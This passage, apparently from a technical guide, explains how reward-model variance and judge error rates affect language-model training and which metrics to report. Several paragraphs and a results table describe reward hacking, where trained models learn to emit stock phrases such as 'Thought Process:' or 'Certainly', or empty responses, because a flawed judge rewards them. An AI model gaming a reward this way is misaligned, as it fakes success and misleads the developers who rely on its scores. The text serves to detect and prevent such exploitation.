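DPO as Frick and colleagues used it depends only on which response scored higher. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses throughout training and learns from the scores themselves, so the gaps between them matter too. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one model's responses to one prompt:

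$$\text{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}\left[(r - \bar r)^2\right]$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average score, and each response counts in proportion to its probability under the model. If all the likely responses score almost the same, training does little to favor one over another. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to $\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$.

Suppose half of the responses are correct. One reward model gives 1 to correct responses and 0 to incorrect ones, and another gives 0.51 and 0.50. Both have a pairwise accuracy of 100%, but the variances of their rewards are 0.25 and 0.000025. If everything else is equal, the minimum training time in the theorem is about 22 times as long for the second model.

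Developers usually rescale scores before training, which would fix this simple case. But rescaling over all prompts and responses does not help if the reward model gives widely spread scores to responses that the model being trained rarely writes and nearly equal scores to common ones.

The variance also depends on the model in training. If a perfect checker gives 1 or 0 and the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the reward variance is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for a model that solves the problem half the time and about 0.001 for one that solves it once in 1,000 tries. Training with the same checker can therefore improve the first model quickly and the second hardly at all. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that different reward models can be best for different starting models, so a single ranking of reward models cannot suit every developer.

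"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that training a language model with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training it with one that ranks almost every pair of responses wrongly. This can happen because accuracy can count every pair equally, including pairs of responses that the language model never writes. The proof uses a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for every response, and it shows that such reward models exist, not that they are common. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training with an imperfect reward model whose rewards varied more could work better than training with the true reward.

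### How much error training tolerates

Suppose the reward is 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one. A correct response then earns TPR on average, and an incorrect one earns 1 − TNR. The difference is

$$J = \text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1$$

The judge with rates of 0.9 and 0.8 has a $J$ of 0.7. It gives correct responses an average reward of 0.9 and incorrect ones 0.2, however rare the correct ones are. GRPO, a common training method, compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, so it still pushes the model towards correct responses. A judge with 19% precision can therefore be useful in training, even though most of the responses it rewards are wrong.

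This reasoning requires the judge's errors to be random, so that the model cannot learn to cause them. *Checking the Checkers* reviews 58 studies of reward errors in training and concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Some of the results it collects are:

| Error in the reward | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|
| Rewards reversed on 40% of questions (Qwen2.5-7B) | 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without errors |
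| The same on 30% of questions (Llama-3.1-8B) | Training collapsed |
| 10% of individual rewards reversed | A loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points |
| Every reference answer replaced by one of the model's own mistakes | A loss of 9.8 points, averaged over five mathematics tests |
| "Certainly" at the start of a response earns a reward | Accuracy stalled at 64.3% |
| The word "python" earns a reward | Accuracy of 0.6%, against 85.6% without errors |

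The last two results come from simple arithmetic tasks with planted errors, but natural errors can be just as destructive. With one language-model judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:", a phrase the judge tended to accept. With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

Higher scores after training, including the 72.0%, are weak evidence that the reward was accurate, at least for these models and this test. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Researchers disagree about why, but one possibility is that the model had already seen the problems.

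Even when errors are random, the same $J$ can lead to different results. In one study of code generation, a $J$ of 0.3 led to a final score of 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of faulty ones. The score without errors was 20.8. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) also treat the two error rates separately and adjust the training to compensate for them. The adjustments helped with both artificial and real errors, but according to *Checking the Checkers*, one of them failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes.

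Above a certain level, a judge's extra accuracy on a benchmark may add little to the performance of the model it trains. The survey reports that training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse than it was before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Yet replacing the rule-based Math-Verify with xVerify as the source of rewards raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points, even though xVerify is much better at matching answers.

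A reward model without any reference answers can come close to a checker too. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same 5,000 mathematics problems with each kind of reward. Its score on MATH500 rose from 71.6% to 79.8% with a rule-based checker and to 78.8%, five fewer problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. On the harder OlympiadBench, the checker added 2.6 points and the reward model 0.1. Training lasted only 60 rounds, and the model may need longer to start exploiting a reward model's weaknesses.

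The rare overrated response from the best-of-N example is even more dangerous in training. A developer who draws 100 samples usually won't get it, but a model in training may write it once, receive a high reward and become more likely to write it again. The benchmark's error rates then no longer apply, because the model's responses differ from those in the test.

### Which measure to report

Each use needs its own measurement, preferably on responses from the generator that the developer will actually use:

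| Use | What to report |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two responses | Pairwise accuracy |
| Accepting or rejecting single responses | True positive and true negative rates at the chosen cut-off, and the precision at the expected share of correct responses |
| Sampling until a response passes | Precision calculated for each problem and then averaged, and the share of problems on which nothing passes |
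| Best-of-N selection | Accuracy of the selected response at the intended N and at larger values, beside random choice, the most common answer and perfect choice |
| Training on fixed pairs | Pairwise accuracy on the model's own responses, including the weakest category |
| Reinforcement learning | Both error rates on the model's own responses at the start and end of training, and the variance of the scores within each prompt |

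Developers using reinforcement learning should also search for responses that earn undeserved rewards, such as empty ones or stock phrases. During training, they should use a separate checker to track the accuracy of the model being trained on problems with known answers. If the reward keeps rising while accuracy stalls or falls, the model has probably begun to exploit the judge.
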